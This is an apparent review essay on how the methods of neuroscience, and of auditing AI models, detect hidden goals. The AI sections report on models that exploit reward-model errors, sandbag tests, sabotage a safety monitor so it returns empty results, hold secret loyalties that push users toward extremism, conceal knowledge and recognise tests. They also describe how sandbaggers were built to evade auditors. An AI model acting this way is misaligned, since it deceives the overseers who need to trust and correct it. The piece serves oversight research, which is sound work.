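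Sejnowski complained that a chip can run any number of programs, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware". Brette, in *Brains as computers*, points out that a computer is a programmable machine, and that it is unclear what a brain's program would be, except as a metaphor. On this view, Donkey Kong isn't a behaviour of the 6502 in the way that singing is a behaviour of a finch, because the same chip runs all three games and the program in the cartridge determines which one.

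This is a strong objection to the lesion experiment because it explains why nobody should have expected to find transistors specific to particular games. It is a weaker objection to the other results, because Jonas and Kording judged the rhythms and the Granger analysis by what the circuits do, which doesn't depend on the game.

Sejnowski also said that brains have spare circuits that can take over when others fail. Mizusaki and O'Donnell (2021), in *Neural circuit function redundancy in brain disorders*, describe this redundancy as existing throughout the nervous system, where very different arrangements of cells and connections can support the same function. But redundancy makes lesions harder to interpret, so it gives little reason to trust lesion studies more in brains than in chips.

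In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster makes a better argument from the same difference. A damaged chip tends either to run or to crash, while damage to a brain often changes behaviour by degrees. In one experiment, researchers used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons in zebrafish larvae, which swim to hold their place in a current. The larvae swam less vigorously after losing some groups, and more often after losing another in an area that researchers had thought important for swimming. Researchers can learn more from effects like these than from a crash, though the effects don't show what the neurons compute.

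Another objection is that a small team designed the 6502, while nobody designed the brain. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij argue in *Modern Alchemy* that reverse engineering can't make sense of things that nobody engineered, and they list Jonas and Kording among the researchers who use reverse engineering to study the mind. Jonas and Kording think the chip should be the easier case, because it has clear modules, one type of transistor and no randomness, so they see little reason to expect a method that fails on the chip to work on a brain.

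Methods that fail on a microprocessor may still work on a brain. A doctor can learn a lot about a heart with a stethoscope, but nothing about a microchip. Averaging nearby neurons may also make more sense than averaging nearby transistors, if neighbouring neurons tend to do similar work. Jonas and Kording grant that this is arguable, though they suspect that brain regions are less uniform than they look. The chip is still a good reason to be cautious about rhythms and tuning curves as evidence, because ones like those in brains appeared in the chip, where they meant almost nothing.

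### Choosing the inputs

A good experimenter would go beyond the three games and write tiny programs, such as one that only adds the same two numbers, then compare the chip's activity as it runs them. Jonas and Kording agree that this would have made the lesions far more informative, but they kept to games because neuroscientists can rarely get a brain to do only one computation at a time.

Benster suggests working up from the smallest parts. An experimenter could set the voltages on one transistor and watch its output, then do the same with a few connected transistors, then with a larger circuit such as an adder. This would probably work on the 6502, but it is less clear what it would achieve in a brain, because nobody knows whether the brain has a similar hierarchy of parts.

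Experimenters can learn a lot about a processor by choosing its inputs, even when they can't see its transistors. In *CacheQuery*, Vila, Guarnieri and colleagues (2019) studied the caches of Intel processors. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of data from the main memory. When it is full, the processor has to discard something to make room, and manufacturers often don't publish the rule that determines what is discarded. The researchers chose which data to request and timed each request. A fast response meant that the data was still in the cache.

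For example, suppose a cache has room for two items. When it is full, the processor might discard the item it has gone longest without using, or the item that arrived first. To find out which, a researcher can request A, B, A, C and then A again. If the processor follows the first rule, it discards B when C arrives, because it has used A more recently, and the last request is fast. If it follows the second rule, it discards A, and the last request is slow.

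An algorithm chose the sequences and pieced together a complete description of each rule. Vila and colleagues recovered rules from three Intel processors this way, including two rules that nobody had documented. In another test on nine rules, some from simulations, they turned eight into short, readable programs.

They had far less data than Jonas and Kording but produced a far better explanation, though of a much smaller system. They could do this because they started with a theory. They assumed that the rule was deterministic, had a limited number of states, and depended on positions in the cache rather than the data stored there. These assumptions let them identify the rule from timing alone. An auditor can choose a model's prompts just as freely, but has no comparable theory of hidden objectives to narrow the possibilities.

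### Where a trained network belongs

A company can give an auditor as complete access to a language model as Jonas and Kording had to their chip. But a model's origins are more like a brain's. People design the layers and the training method, but not the circuits that form during training. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that neither gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, nor natural selection favors structures that people can read.

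Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that even complete data about a neural network may not lead to a short explanation of how it works. (Kording also worked on the chip study.) Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and engineers understand those lines. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog.

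Part of the reason is that the world is full of details. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules. No list that short covers everything people know about balloons, including that they may be rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will ever describe a language model both briefly and completely. An auditor who asks about one goal needs much less than that, and the goal might have a short description even if the model doesn't.

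Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying how a network learns instead of studying the trained network. This is an argument for auditors to ask to see the training data and rewards as well as the weights.

Trained networks are also both redundant and brittle. Both McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda found that language models often compensate when researchers disable one of their parts. Yet *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling 3 of the more than 1.1 billion neurons in one large model made it fail completely. Those neurons are like the 1,560 transistors whose loss stopped every game. The model can't work without them, but that doesn't explain any particular thing it does.

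Some of the redundancy may only be apparent. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that what looks like repair can come from parts that already oppose each other in the undamaged model, rather than from a spare part taking over. The late layers that McGrath and colleagues saw lowering the leading answer's score work in much the same way.

Tuning is also an unreliable guide to a unit's importance in artificial neural networks. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, cites studies in which the tuning of individual units mattered far less to a network's performance than neuroscientists would expect, and strong tuning sometimes went with worse performance.

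Sejnowski's point about software applies only partly to AI models. A model stores what it has learned in the same weights that do its computing, much as a brain does in its synapses. But a prompt works a little like a program, since the same weights can translate a letter or write code, depending on the prompt. A part that a model needs for one set of prompts but not another may therefore be no more specialised for those prompts than a transistor is for Donkey Kong.

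### Practising on systems with known workings

Jonas and Kording propose that neuroscientists test their methods on systems that people already understand. They describe the microprocessor as "a sieve for ideas". If a method can't find the registers or the adder in a 6502, researchers should improve it before relying on it to explain a brain. A simulated chip can supply as much data as they want, and they can check every answer. But they would need to test on more than one chip, or their methods might work only on the 6502.

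AI researchers have begun to do this with circuits, by which they mean sets of a model's parts and connections that together produce some behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, warns that a proposed circuit may capture only part of the computation and can be hard to validate. Researchers usually test a circuit by replacing the signals from outside it and measuring how closely the model's output matches the original.

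Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, checked that test on small networks with known mechanisms. They altered circuits by swapping some of the right parts for wrong ones, keeping the size the same. In one task, when they replaced the outside signals with zeros, an altered circuit scored better than the true mechanism in 72% of comparisons. These altered circuits matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average. When they used signals from other prompts instead of zeros, the wrong circuit scored better in only about 1% of comparisons. This contrast is somewhat biased against using zeros, because Geng and colleagues also used signals from other prompts to decide which circuit was better. But even without zeros, when they compared pairs of circuits that four automated methods found in ordinary language models, the worse circuit scored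 better in 13% to 24% of pairs.

Lindsay thinks artificial neural networks make a better testing ground than chips, because their units add up weighted inputs, roughly as neurons do. Lindsay also warns that researchers who already know the answer may credit a method with a discovery that their own knowledge guided. Jonas and Kording's finding of clock signals is arguably an example. Lindsay would rather apply a method to a network that nobody understands, use the result to predict the outcome of a new experiment, and then run the experiment.

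Researchers can avoid this danger and still have an answer to check against if the people looking for the answer don't already know it. Experiments that plant a goal in a model can work this way, provided nobody tells the auditors what the goal is.

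## Tests of auditors on models with planted goals

Researchers test auditors with auditing games, in which one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. Jonas and Kording similarly used a microprocessor to test the methods of neuroscience.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the reward model that graded its answers, then trained it not to admit this. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four auditing teams found the hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that the successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed had only an API.

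The successful teams had both white-box access and the training data, and the other team had neither, so this result is weaker evidence for white-box access than it is often taken to be. Somebody who searches the training data may find a goal without looking at activations. Also, only one team was limited to API access, and if such a team had an even chance of success, one failure would be no surprise.

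Human teams can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first attempt. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that played it many times. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools that examine its activations. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it got stuck on an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both the training-data search and the activation tools were key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so its results on an unfamiliar model might be worse.

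### Fifty-six models

AuditBench is a broader test than one model with one goal. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation. Others need a particular context, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. There are four models for each behaviour because Sheshadri and colleagues planted it using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

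The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any of the guesses described the planted behaviour.

With plain chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Three other black-box tools let the agent give the model raw text to continue, start the model's reply for it, or have it write the user's next message. None of the three helped until the researchers added a second language model that wrote many varied prompts for the agent.

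| What the agent had besides plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text to continue, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| The user's next message, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| The start of the reply, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three tools without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, a program that tests models in automated conversations | 30.9% |
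| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools are all black-box, meaning they don't use the model's activations. But a company's ordinary API may not let an auditor write the start of a reply or remove the chat format, so an outsider with "black-box access" might have only the tools in the top row.

White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the average success rate was 46.9% with white-box tools and 40.2% with plain chat. On models that had learned it from conversations and had the same weaker training, white-box tools made almost no difference. With the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points on average.

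The models that were hardest to audit had learned the behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Averaged over its tools, the agent succeeded on these models 22.2% of the time, compared with 51.3% on the easiest models. No tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest models.

Each success rate in the table is based on 896 attempts, so chance differences between attempts matter little. But the attempts cover only 14 behaviours, and a tool's ranking could easily change with a different 14. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, and the agent knew that there was something to find. Nine of its ten guesses could also be wrong without affecting its score. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how often such an agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

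### Evidence the agent didn't use

Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In two thirds of the attempts where the agent could give the model raw text to continue, it never did. When the agent could write the start of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made the model claim faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Petri's transcripts helped the agent detect models' deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without the transcripts. But the agent relied on them so heavily that it asked far fewer questions of its own. It detected another behaviour, withholding information from users who might harm animals, in only 37 attempts, compared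 with 60 without the transcripts.

The agent also failed to understand some clues. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only produces the answers the tests expect. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features, showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who already knew about the cheating would have seen the connection. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never tested for the cheating.

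The same tool worked much better on models that were sceptical of AI regulation. With plain chat, the agent found the scepticism in one of 16 attempts on one of these models. With the tool, it saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about specific laws, and succeeded in 8 of 16. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. No white-box tool helped with the models that praised Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

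### A loyalty to one politician

Many of AuditBench's behaviours show up in replies to ordinary questions. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied a behaviour that almost never does. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to be secretly loyal to one politician. When a user showed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to take extreme action. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

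The models did this in about 70% of the test conversations where they were meant to. They did it in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the triggering views, and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians.

Lamerton and Roger then tested auditors with different amounts of knowledge:

1. The auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives.
2. The auditor also knows that models can be secretly loyal to someone.
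3. The auditor also knows what kind of user triggers the loyalty, but not whom it serves.
4. The auditor knows whom it serves, but not what triggers it.
5. The auditor knows both.

At each level they tried five fixed techniques, including direct questions and writing the start of the model's reply. They ran ten handwritten prompts three times each for every technique. At the first three levels, no technique revealed the loyalty in any model. When the auditor knew the politician's name, direct questions revealed it in 7% to 17% of answers from the models with the most concentrated training data. No other technique did better on any of these models, except that one reached 13% on a model where direct questions reached 10%, and another reached 10% where direct questions reached 7%.

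Zero detections in 30 answers is weak evidence about any single technique, since the true detection rate could still be almost 10%. But each model gave 450 answers across all five techniques and the first three levels, with no detections. More answers to the same handwritten prompts probably wouldn't have changed this.

Lamerton and Roger say that detection remained low even when the auditor knew the politician, but this seems too pessimistic for an auditor who can ask repeatedly. If each answer has a 17% chance of revealing the loyalty, there is over a 99% chance that at least one of 30 answers will reveal it. When the researchers checked by hand, they found no such answers from the original Qwen models, which didn't have the planted loyalty. An auditor could therefore ask 30 questions about each of 500 politicians, for a total of 15,000 answers, which isn't much for a computer. This would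 work only if the beneficiary was on the list, and it would work much less well on models trained with the loyal examples diluted among ordinary conversations. The best technique revealed the loyalty in only 3% of those models' answers, and for one of the models no technique revealed it at all.

They also tested the models with Petri, and when its instructions included both the politician and the trigger, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations, depending on the model's size. But the smallest original Qwen model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of its conversations, although nobody had trained it to be loyal. An auditor therefore has to compare each result with results for other politicians or an unaltered model before calling it loyalty. With the five fixed techniques and full knowledge, one loyal model supported the right politician in 18% of answers, and four others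 did so in 4% to 8%.

Reading the training data worked better than questioning the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how worrying each conversation was in samples of 100 training conversations. When one in eight conversations came from the loyalty training, five of the seven top-rated conversations came from it. When only one in 32 did, one of the three top-rated conversations came from it. These numbers are small, but an auditor would need only one such conversation to start asking about the right politician. However, a careful attacker might write training data that looks harmless.

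### When the auditor has the right suspicion

A model's ordinary answers can contain traces of a hidden intention that readers miss. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) told a model in a secret instruction that it wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully because it had no opportunity to do harm. The model then answered everyday questions, such as what to do after receiving too much change. Amram removed every answer that looked suspicious.

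To detect the instruction, Amram used a base model, which is a language model before its makers train it to be an assistant. The base model read a description of an assistant, then calculated how likely that assistant would be to give the answer. For each answer *x*, the score was

log P(*x* | the assistant secretly wants to harm the user) − log P(*x* | an ordinary assistant).

Each score is the logarithm of a Bayes factor, so adding the scores of several answers combines their evidence. If the average score were 0.1, a single answer would favour the harmful description by a factor of about 1.1, and 30 answers by a factor of *e*³, or about 20.

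With 30 answers, this method reached an AUROC of 0.94. Two language models that Amram asked to compare the two possible instructions scored 0.48 and 0.36, no better than guessing. The base model from another company's model family did nearly as well as the first base model, so an auditor with black-box access to a closed model could try the method with an open one.

The auditor has to supply the description, though, and Amram's closely matched the real instructions. The hidden intention also came from an instruction rather than training. Within those limits, the result shows that black-box answers can contain enough evidence to test a suspicion even when nobody could form that suspicion by reading them.

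### Games with innocent models

An auditor who finds every hidden goal is of little use if they also flag every model without one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors for both missed detections and false accusations. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test than one could, for example to hide a dangerous ability. One team made five models from Llama 3.3 70B, of which two sandbagged on some tests and three did not. The team could prove that the two were sandbagging because they did much better when the prompt contained a password.

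The team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes on the activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three non-sandbagging models as sandbaggers. In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. It then classified two of the five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

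The transcripts misled the auditors because the other team had planned for the audit. The sandbagging models imitated a real, weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked ordinary. The models that weren't sandbagging had odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, that made them look suspicious and caused false alarms in the probes. The auditors' black-box methods had mostly worked in an earlier practice game, when the other team made little effort to deceive them.

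Fine-tuning was better at recovering hidden ability than at detecting sandbagging. Training on a single correct answer brought out the sandbaggers' full ability, but it also improved some of the models that weren't sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may therefore be able to fine-tune it on a few examples and measure it again, without determining whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that this may work more easily on models locked with a password than on models that sandbag without being trained to.

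An audit at Anthropic went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two that were not. When asked to fix a crashing safety monitor, one of the saboteurs made it return empty results. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and a human researcher, who had two hours to judge all five models from the auditor's results, classified every one correctly.

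The automated auditor's summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had usually spotted the sabotage in individual transcripts, but those few high scores had little effect on averages over thousands of conversations, many of which contained unrelated bad behaviour. Averaging activations over tokens has much the same problem. The human researcher avoided it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

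The auditors in both games looked for a known kind of misbehaviour among five models, some of them innocent. The clearest difference was that nobody had trained Anthropic's saboteurs to hide what they were doing, while the auditors' opponents in Taylor and colleagues' game had built both the sandbaggers and the innocent models to defeat the audit. One of Anthropic's saboteurs wrote about its "hidden goal" in its reasoning.

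### How much each kind of access adds

These games compare auditors who differ in several ways at once. For three tasks, Goyal and colleagues varied access more systematically, along with the number of queries and the size of the auditor's probe, and trained new probes for each combination.

In the fairness task, a probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 answers from each. With a reasonably large probe, more answers reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on the model's outputs, so the auditor's main problem is having too few of them.

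**Falsified responses.** The auditor asks about one applicant, and a dishonest company returns the model's response to another. The company picks a similar applicant for whom the model gives the opposite answer with about the same confidence. In tests on 1,500 small classifiers, probes given only the yes-or-no answer did no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.50), regardless of probe size or the number of queries, because a "yes" looks the same whichever applicant it belongs to.

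Adding the logit raised the average AUROC by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps more information about who the applicant was. This brought the average to about 0.69, far better than guessing but still with many errors. The probe could succeed because the company returned genuine activations from the wrong applicant. A company that also forged the activations might avoid detection, though Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many layers consistently is harder than changing one answer.

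Giving the lie-detection probe access to one hidden layer, the one nearest the output, raised its average AUROC across the four large language models by 0.13. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with that one layer and 100 labelled replies achieved an AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 achieved with 3,000 labelled replies and no hidden layers. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text.

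The comparison is a little unfair to black-box auditors. The probes received the text only as a compressed count of its word pieces, so they couldn't use its meaning as a person or a language model would. An auditor that understood the text better might have reduced the advantage of seeing a hidden layer.

These probes were trained on models instructed to deceive, and their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds of lie. They did worst when a model, under pressure from a user who might cause harm, gave a different answer from its usual one. On that kind of lie, Llama's probe scored 0.49 and Mistral's 0.47, no better than guessing, and using more layers made the results worse. More training data also slightly lowered average performance on new kinds of lie. The probes had apparently learned to detect signs that a model had been told to lie, which don't help when it lies without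 being told to.

### Why the results seem to conflict

These experiments appear to disagree about whether deeper access helps. The teams with weights and training data won the game run by Marks and colleagues, yet in AuditBench the best tools were black-box. Probes were excellent at detecting familiar lies and poor at detecting new ones. Much of the disagreement disappears once the results are sorted by what the auditor already knew:

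| What the auditor was looking for | What the auditor had to go on | What access to internals added |
|---|---|---|
| A fairness gap | The exact quantity to measure | Very little |
| A falsified response | Labelled examples of the same trick | A rise in AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.69 |
| A familiar kind of lie | Labelled examples of that kind | A rise in AUROC of 0.13 from the first visible layer |
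| A new kind of lie | Labelled examples of another kind | A gain for some kinds, a loss for others |
| An unknown behaviour, AuditBench's easiest models | Only the fact that there was one | 6.7 percentage points more success |
| An unknown behaviour, AuditBench's hardest models | Only the fact that there was one | 3.8 percentage points less success |

Internal signals helped most when the auditor already knew exactly what to look for and the outputs didn't contain the answer, and much less when the auditor first had to work out what to look for. A probe needs examples of what it should detect, and an auditor looking for an unknown goal has none. Tools such as sparse autoencoders don't need examples, but someone still has to recognise which of many features matters.

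Training data helps with this problem because it can give an auditor something specific to suspect. This may be why it was so useful to Anthropic's agents and why a few conversations could have exposed the loyalty to a politician. In AuditBench, the agent couldn't read the training data. The most successful black-box tool, which succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on the easiest models, may have partly substituted for it, since a model trained on documents about its behaviour may produce similar text when it continues raw text. Similarly, the models that favoured Anthropic's researchers revealed this by writing messages like those of the users in their training data.

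How easily an auditor can detect a goal also depends on the kind of goal. Any auditor who chats with a model that flatters everyone will see the flattery, but the models that supported the politician did so only with certain users. Even good questions can completely fail to reveal a goal like this. If the model also works against the audit, as the sandbagging models in effect did, an auditor can mistake a behaviour that appears in every test for ordinary incompetence.

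Some of the differences between tools will probably shrink as agents improve. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the output of their white-box tools heavily before the agent could use it, and they expect more capable agents to need less help. Their agent's model is now more than a year old, and a stronger one might notice the programming clue and test it. AuditBench's ranking therefore doesn't establish how useful white-box access will be to later agents.

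### Do planted goals resemble real ones?

In all these experiments, someone planted the behaviour on purpose. A goal that arises during ordinary training might be spread through the model differently, and methods that find planted goals might miss it. Researchers call models with planted behaviours "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people. Like biologists, they worry about how far their results carry over.

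Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the planting method matters. They gave small models three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. They used seven training methods to make 61 models, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They tried to find the quirks with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and a variant of it.

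Results varied widely between models that behaved alike. Which training method made the quirk easiest or hardest to find depended on the quirk, the tool and the original model. But the hardest models to find it in often included those in which the researchers had worked the quirk into an ordinary stage of training, and "student" models that had learned it from other models' replies. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly and 16.3% of the time in the students.

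The methods generally worked best when the researchers could compare the model with the version from before they planted the quirk. An outside auditor of a commercial model may have no earlier version to compare it with. Even if the company supplies one, it may already have the goal the auditor is looking for, or differ in many other ways.

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) gives a reason to suspect that planted goals are too hard to find, although the evidence above suggests they are too easy. Planting a behaviour can damage a model, and some damaged models are harder to read. In one published set, the models' conversation scores averaged 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to tell from the original's. Some could answer "yes" or "no" but could no longer explain why, so an auditor who asked for reasons learned nothing.

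Wang and colleagues also re-examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens tended to reveal the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The training method may affect both, so the correlation doesn't prove that damage to a model hides its quirk. Still, an auditor could miss a planted goal because the model was badly made, or find one because its traces are unnaturally obvious.

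The success rates in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often auditors would find a real hidden goal. Comparisons are more useful, especially when they hold across several ways of planting the behaviour. Knowing what to look for helps in very different experiments, from lie detectors to secret loyalties, and would probably also help with goals that arise by accident. One tool's advantage over another is much less likely to carry over to such goals.

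Researchers can also check auditors on behaviours that nobody planted. According to Anthropic, one of its agents found several in its Claude 4 models, including a "spiritual bliss" state that the company had already described in its report on those models. Such cases confirm that the methods can find real behaviours, but nobody can count the ones they missed. The same agent found seven of ten behaviours planted in test models, and researchers know that it missed three only because they had planted them.

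Deliberate planting is also realistic for some threats. A dishonest developer or an attacker who poisons the training data would do roughly what Lamerton and Roger did, perhaps with better data. Models whose goals arise unintentionally may differ most from models with planted goals in how they respond to the audit itself. Treutlein and colleagues point out that a saboteur could behave well whenever it recognised a test and cause damage only in real use. They had not trained any of their saboteurs to do this.

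## Subjects that know they are being measured

Brain researchers seldom study subjects who behave well only because they recognise a test. Their volunteers usually follow instructions and have no reason to mislead anyone. Researchers lose this advantage when they use fMRI to detect lies or to test whether a patient is faking memory loss.

### Lie detection by fMRI

*Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* describes two ways an interrogator could use a scanner. One is to show suspects a picture of the crime scene and look for signs that they recognise it. The other is to look for signs of mental conflict, on the assumption that the truth comes naturally and a liar has to hold it back.

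In the laboratory, researchers often tell people when to lie. *Sex, Lies and fMRI* describes an experiment with 120 questions, half personal and half about general knowledge. For half of each kind, participants saw an instruction on the screen to answer falsely. They weren't trying to fool anyone, so their scans may show the effort of following an odd instruction rather than an intention to deceive. The lie-detecting probes that Goyal and colleagues trained on models instructed to deceive had much the same weakness, and did far worse on other lies.

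Most such studies found more activity in prefrontal regions when people lied or hid what they knew. However, *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* notes that even studies with similar procedures did not fully replicate each other. The results are also group averages, whereas an interrogator needs to know about one person.

In 2011 Giorgio Ganis and colleagues tested how well fMRI could identify individuals who were concealing something. It was 100% accurate when people didn't try to evade detection and 33% accurate when they did. Evidently, a signal that people can't directly control, such as the blood flow that fMRI measures, can still be unreliable when they don't cooperate.

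Honest people may also react to being tested. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* warns that a questioner who expects guilt may reveal that expectation through tone of voice, which could affect the suspect's brain activity.

The test can also change how people lie. In *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, 19 participants stole an object as instructed, then answered questions in a scanner while attached to a fake lie detector made of two dummy electrodes and a finger grip. Their beliefs about the chance of detection affected their lying.

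### Scores too low for guessing

People who seek compensation after a head injury sometimes exaggerate their memory loss. In one common type of test, the person looks at 50 drawings and then has to pick each one from a pair that also contains a new drawing. Someone who remembers nothing will have to guess and should get about 25 right, while someone who remembers the drawings but wants to seem impaired may pick the wrong one more often than a guesser would.

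The probability of getting 15 or fewer right by guessing is

[C(50, 0) + C(50, 1) + … + C(50, 15)] / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.003,

where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* answers are right. If 1,000 people with no memory of the drawings took the test, only about three would score that low. Anyone who does has probably recognised many of the drawings and avoided them. A psychologist can therefore detect concealed knowledge from behaviour alone, without a scan or a theory of how memory works. An ordinary score doesn't clear anyone, though, because many people who fake memory loss never score below chance.

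An auditor can use the same reasoning on a model that may be hiding an ability, and can ask far more questions. On 10,000 questions with two options each, a model that guessed would score 48.5% or less only about once in 700 audits.

The auditor would have to choose the test's wrong options carefully. A person who has forgotten a drawing has no reason to prefer the new one, but a model that knows little chemistry may prefer a popular misconception and score below chance without sandbagging. The test would probably also have missed the sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' game, which copied a weaker model's answers and so made ordinary mistakes.

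### Concealment in unrelated text

Auditors often don't know which subject to ask about. Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) therefore tested in *Seamless Deception* whether a model that hides one kind of knowledge can be detected when it writes about something else. They trained some models to conceal what they knew about a harmless subject, such as athletes or wars, and only instructed others to do so in the prompt. They then had all these models write short stories on other subjects, and used a classifier to try to distinguish the stories from those of the unaltered models.

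The classifier was right 98% of the time about models trained to conceal and 63% of the time about models instructed to conceal, where guessing would give 50%. The training seems to have damaged the models' writing. Their stories averaged 228 different three-word sequences, compared with 314 for the instructed models. Ten computer science students who read examples from one small model were right 70% of the time about the trained version and 64% of the time about the instructed version, but they often disagreed with one another.

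On four larger models, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-5, the classifier detected instructed concealment no better than chance, even after training on stories from the same model. Making the classifier bigger didn't help. In a family of Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, instructed concealment also became harder to detect as the models grew, while trained concealment stayed easy to detect.

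Ashok and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at concealing knowledge, but their experiment supports the narrower claim that auditors can't count on finding traces of an instruction to conceal in unrelated text. A model told to hide what it knows about athletes has nothing to hide in a story about a dragon. A larger model may leave no trace in the story simply because it is better at applying the instruction only where it is relevant.

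Ashok and colleagues recommend that companies release their models' weights, so that auditors can query a model without a hidden prompt. That would work, but an auditor worried only about hidden instructions just needs the company to give them control of the entire prompt.

### How often models recognise a test

A model can recognise a test with or without saying so in its answer or its written reasoning. Auditors can count the stated cases by reading. To look for unstated ones, Anthropic has used written descriptions of activations, including those from natural language autoencoders. Its results for two models appear below, with results for a third from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). (A system card is a company's report on its tests of a new model.)

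| Model and setting | What the researchers counted | Awareness stated | Awareness found only in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, simulated conversations that test its behaviour | Turns | 1.1% | 6.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, real coding work at Anthropic | Turns | 0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, a test of destructive actions while coding | Transcripts | 0% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research's tests at very high reasoning effort | Samples | 41.1% | Not reported |
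| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research's tests at maximum effort | Samples | 50.6% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated continuations of real coding tasks at OpenAI | Attempts | 9.6% | Not reported |

These rates are hard to compare. A transcript contains many turns, so it gives more chances to find awareness. Some of the tests are also much easier to recognize as tests than others.

Descriptions of Mythos Preview's activations seem to miss a lot. The model said that it might be in a test in 1.1% of turns, but the descriptions showed signs of this awareness in only about a quarter of those (0.3% of all turns) and no sign of it in the rest (0.8%). One reason may be that Anthropic took each description from the start of a turn, before the model had written anything. A further 9.4% of turns were too ambiguous to classify. Anthropic also trained a probe to detect awareness, and its results agreed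 only weakly with the descriptions.

The real coding work is a useful comparison because any awareness of being tested found there is probably a false alarm. Anthropic found such awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, far below the rate in the tests, but cautions that false alarms could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

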